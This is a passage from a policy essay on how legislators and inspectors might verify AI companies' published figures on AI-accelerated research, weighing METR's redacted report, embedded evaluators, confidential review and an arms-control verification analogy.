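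Nobody can tell from a first release whether Anthropic made the measure easier, but the second release will change that. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly. It has also urged other laboratories to publish similar figures using a public method, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Anthropic described the index as a prototype, so it will probably change the method for good reasons. A legislator could ask it to publish each new figure under the old method as well, so that readers can tell a change in the definition from a change in the work.

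OpenAI's research intern fares worse under the same questions in one respect, because OpenAI never published a score that would have meant failure. To his credit, Altman did set the deadline eleven months ahead.

### Whether inspection gives away secrets

The best argument against inspection is that inspectors need the same evidence that competitors would most like to have. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report on these grounds. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give rivals "a roadmap". That would speed up the race and so worsen the risks METR was worried about. The concern is legitimate, since when DeepSeek published its methods, American companies were free to use them.

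One reply is that an inspector can see information without publishing it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and the public got a shorter one, but a regulator or a committee of legislators could read the full version in confidence. thezvi suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. The weakness of METR's arrangement was that Anthropic decided what to cut. If an official who had read the full report decided instead, the company would have to justify each redaction and would find it harder to remove evidence that was merely embarrassing. But legislators leak, and a committee that reads a secret report can't easily explain its vote to the public.

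Embedded evaluators raise a milder form of the same difficulty. A company already trusts its own researchers with its secrets, so giving a few more people similar access adds little risk if they sign similar agreements. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so all four companies evidently thought the risk was tolerable. But an evaluator bound by an employee's agreement may be no freer than an employee to warn anyone, so the agreement has to protect the right to publish conclusions, as METR's did.

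An inspector can also measure only what the check requires. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors checked compliance with the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it allowed, but they carried different warheads. Experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons coming from the warheads, with little disruption to the missile forces and without anyone having to hand over a warhead design.

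Re-rating 400 pieces of work would be a similar kind of check, since the auditor would publish one percentage and an error rate without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. The comparison fails for most other questions about AI. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, while no equivalent test can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Rivals can also learn something from a single number. Any laboratory that read METR's figure of 1.9 learned that using AI heavily in research seems to help, even though the figure came with no methods.

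A company that wants privacy could stop publishing figures, and a rule that punished every unverified figure might encourage it to. Anthropic's index and OpenAI's usage data are flawed, but outsiders would know less without them. A narrower rule would let companies keep their research speed private but require them to let someone check any figure they use to win investors or influence a law. It would not help with a company that conceals dangerous progress, so regulators would still need some right to inspect companies without their consent.

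The objection is strongest between states. An American evaluator who sells Anthropic's secrets can go to prison, but a Chinese inspector who takes them home can't be sued, and Beijing would have the same worry about Americans. The missile treaty shows that two hostile governments can sometimes agree on a measurement that reveals very little, but they had first agreed on which missile to ban. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing were still using different names for their AI talks, and neither had announced what kind of AI research it would limit or let the other measure.
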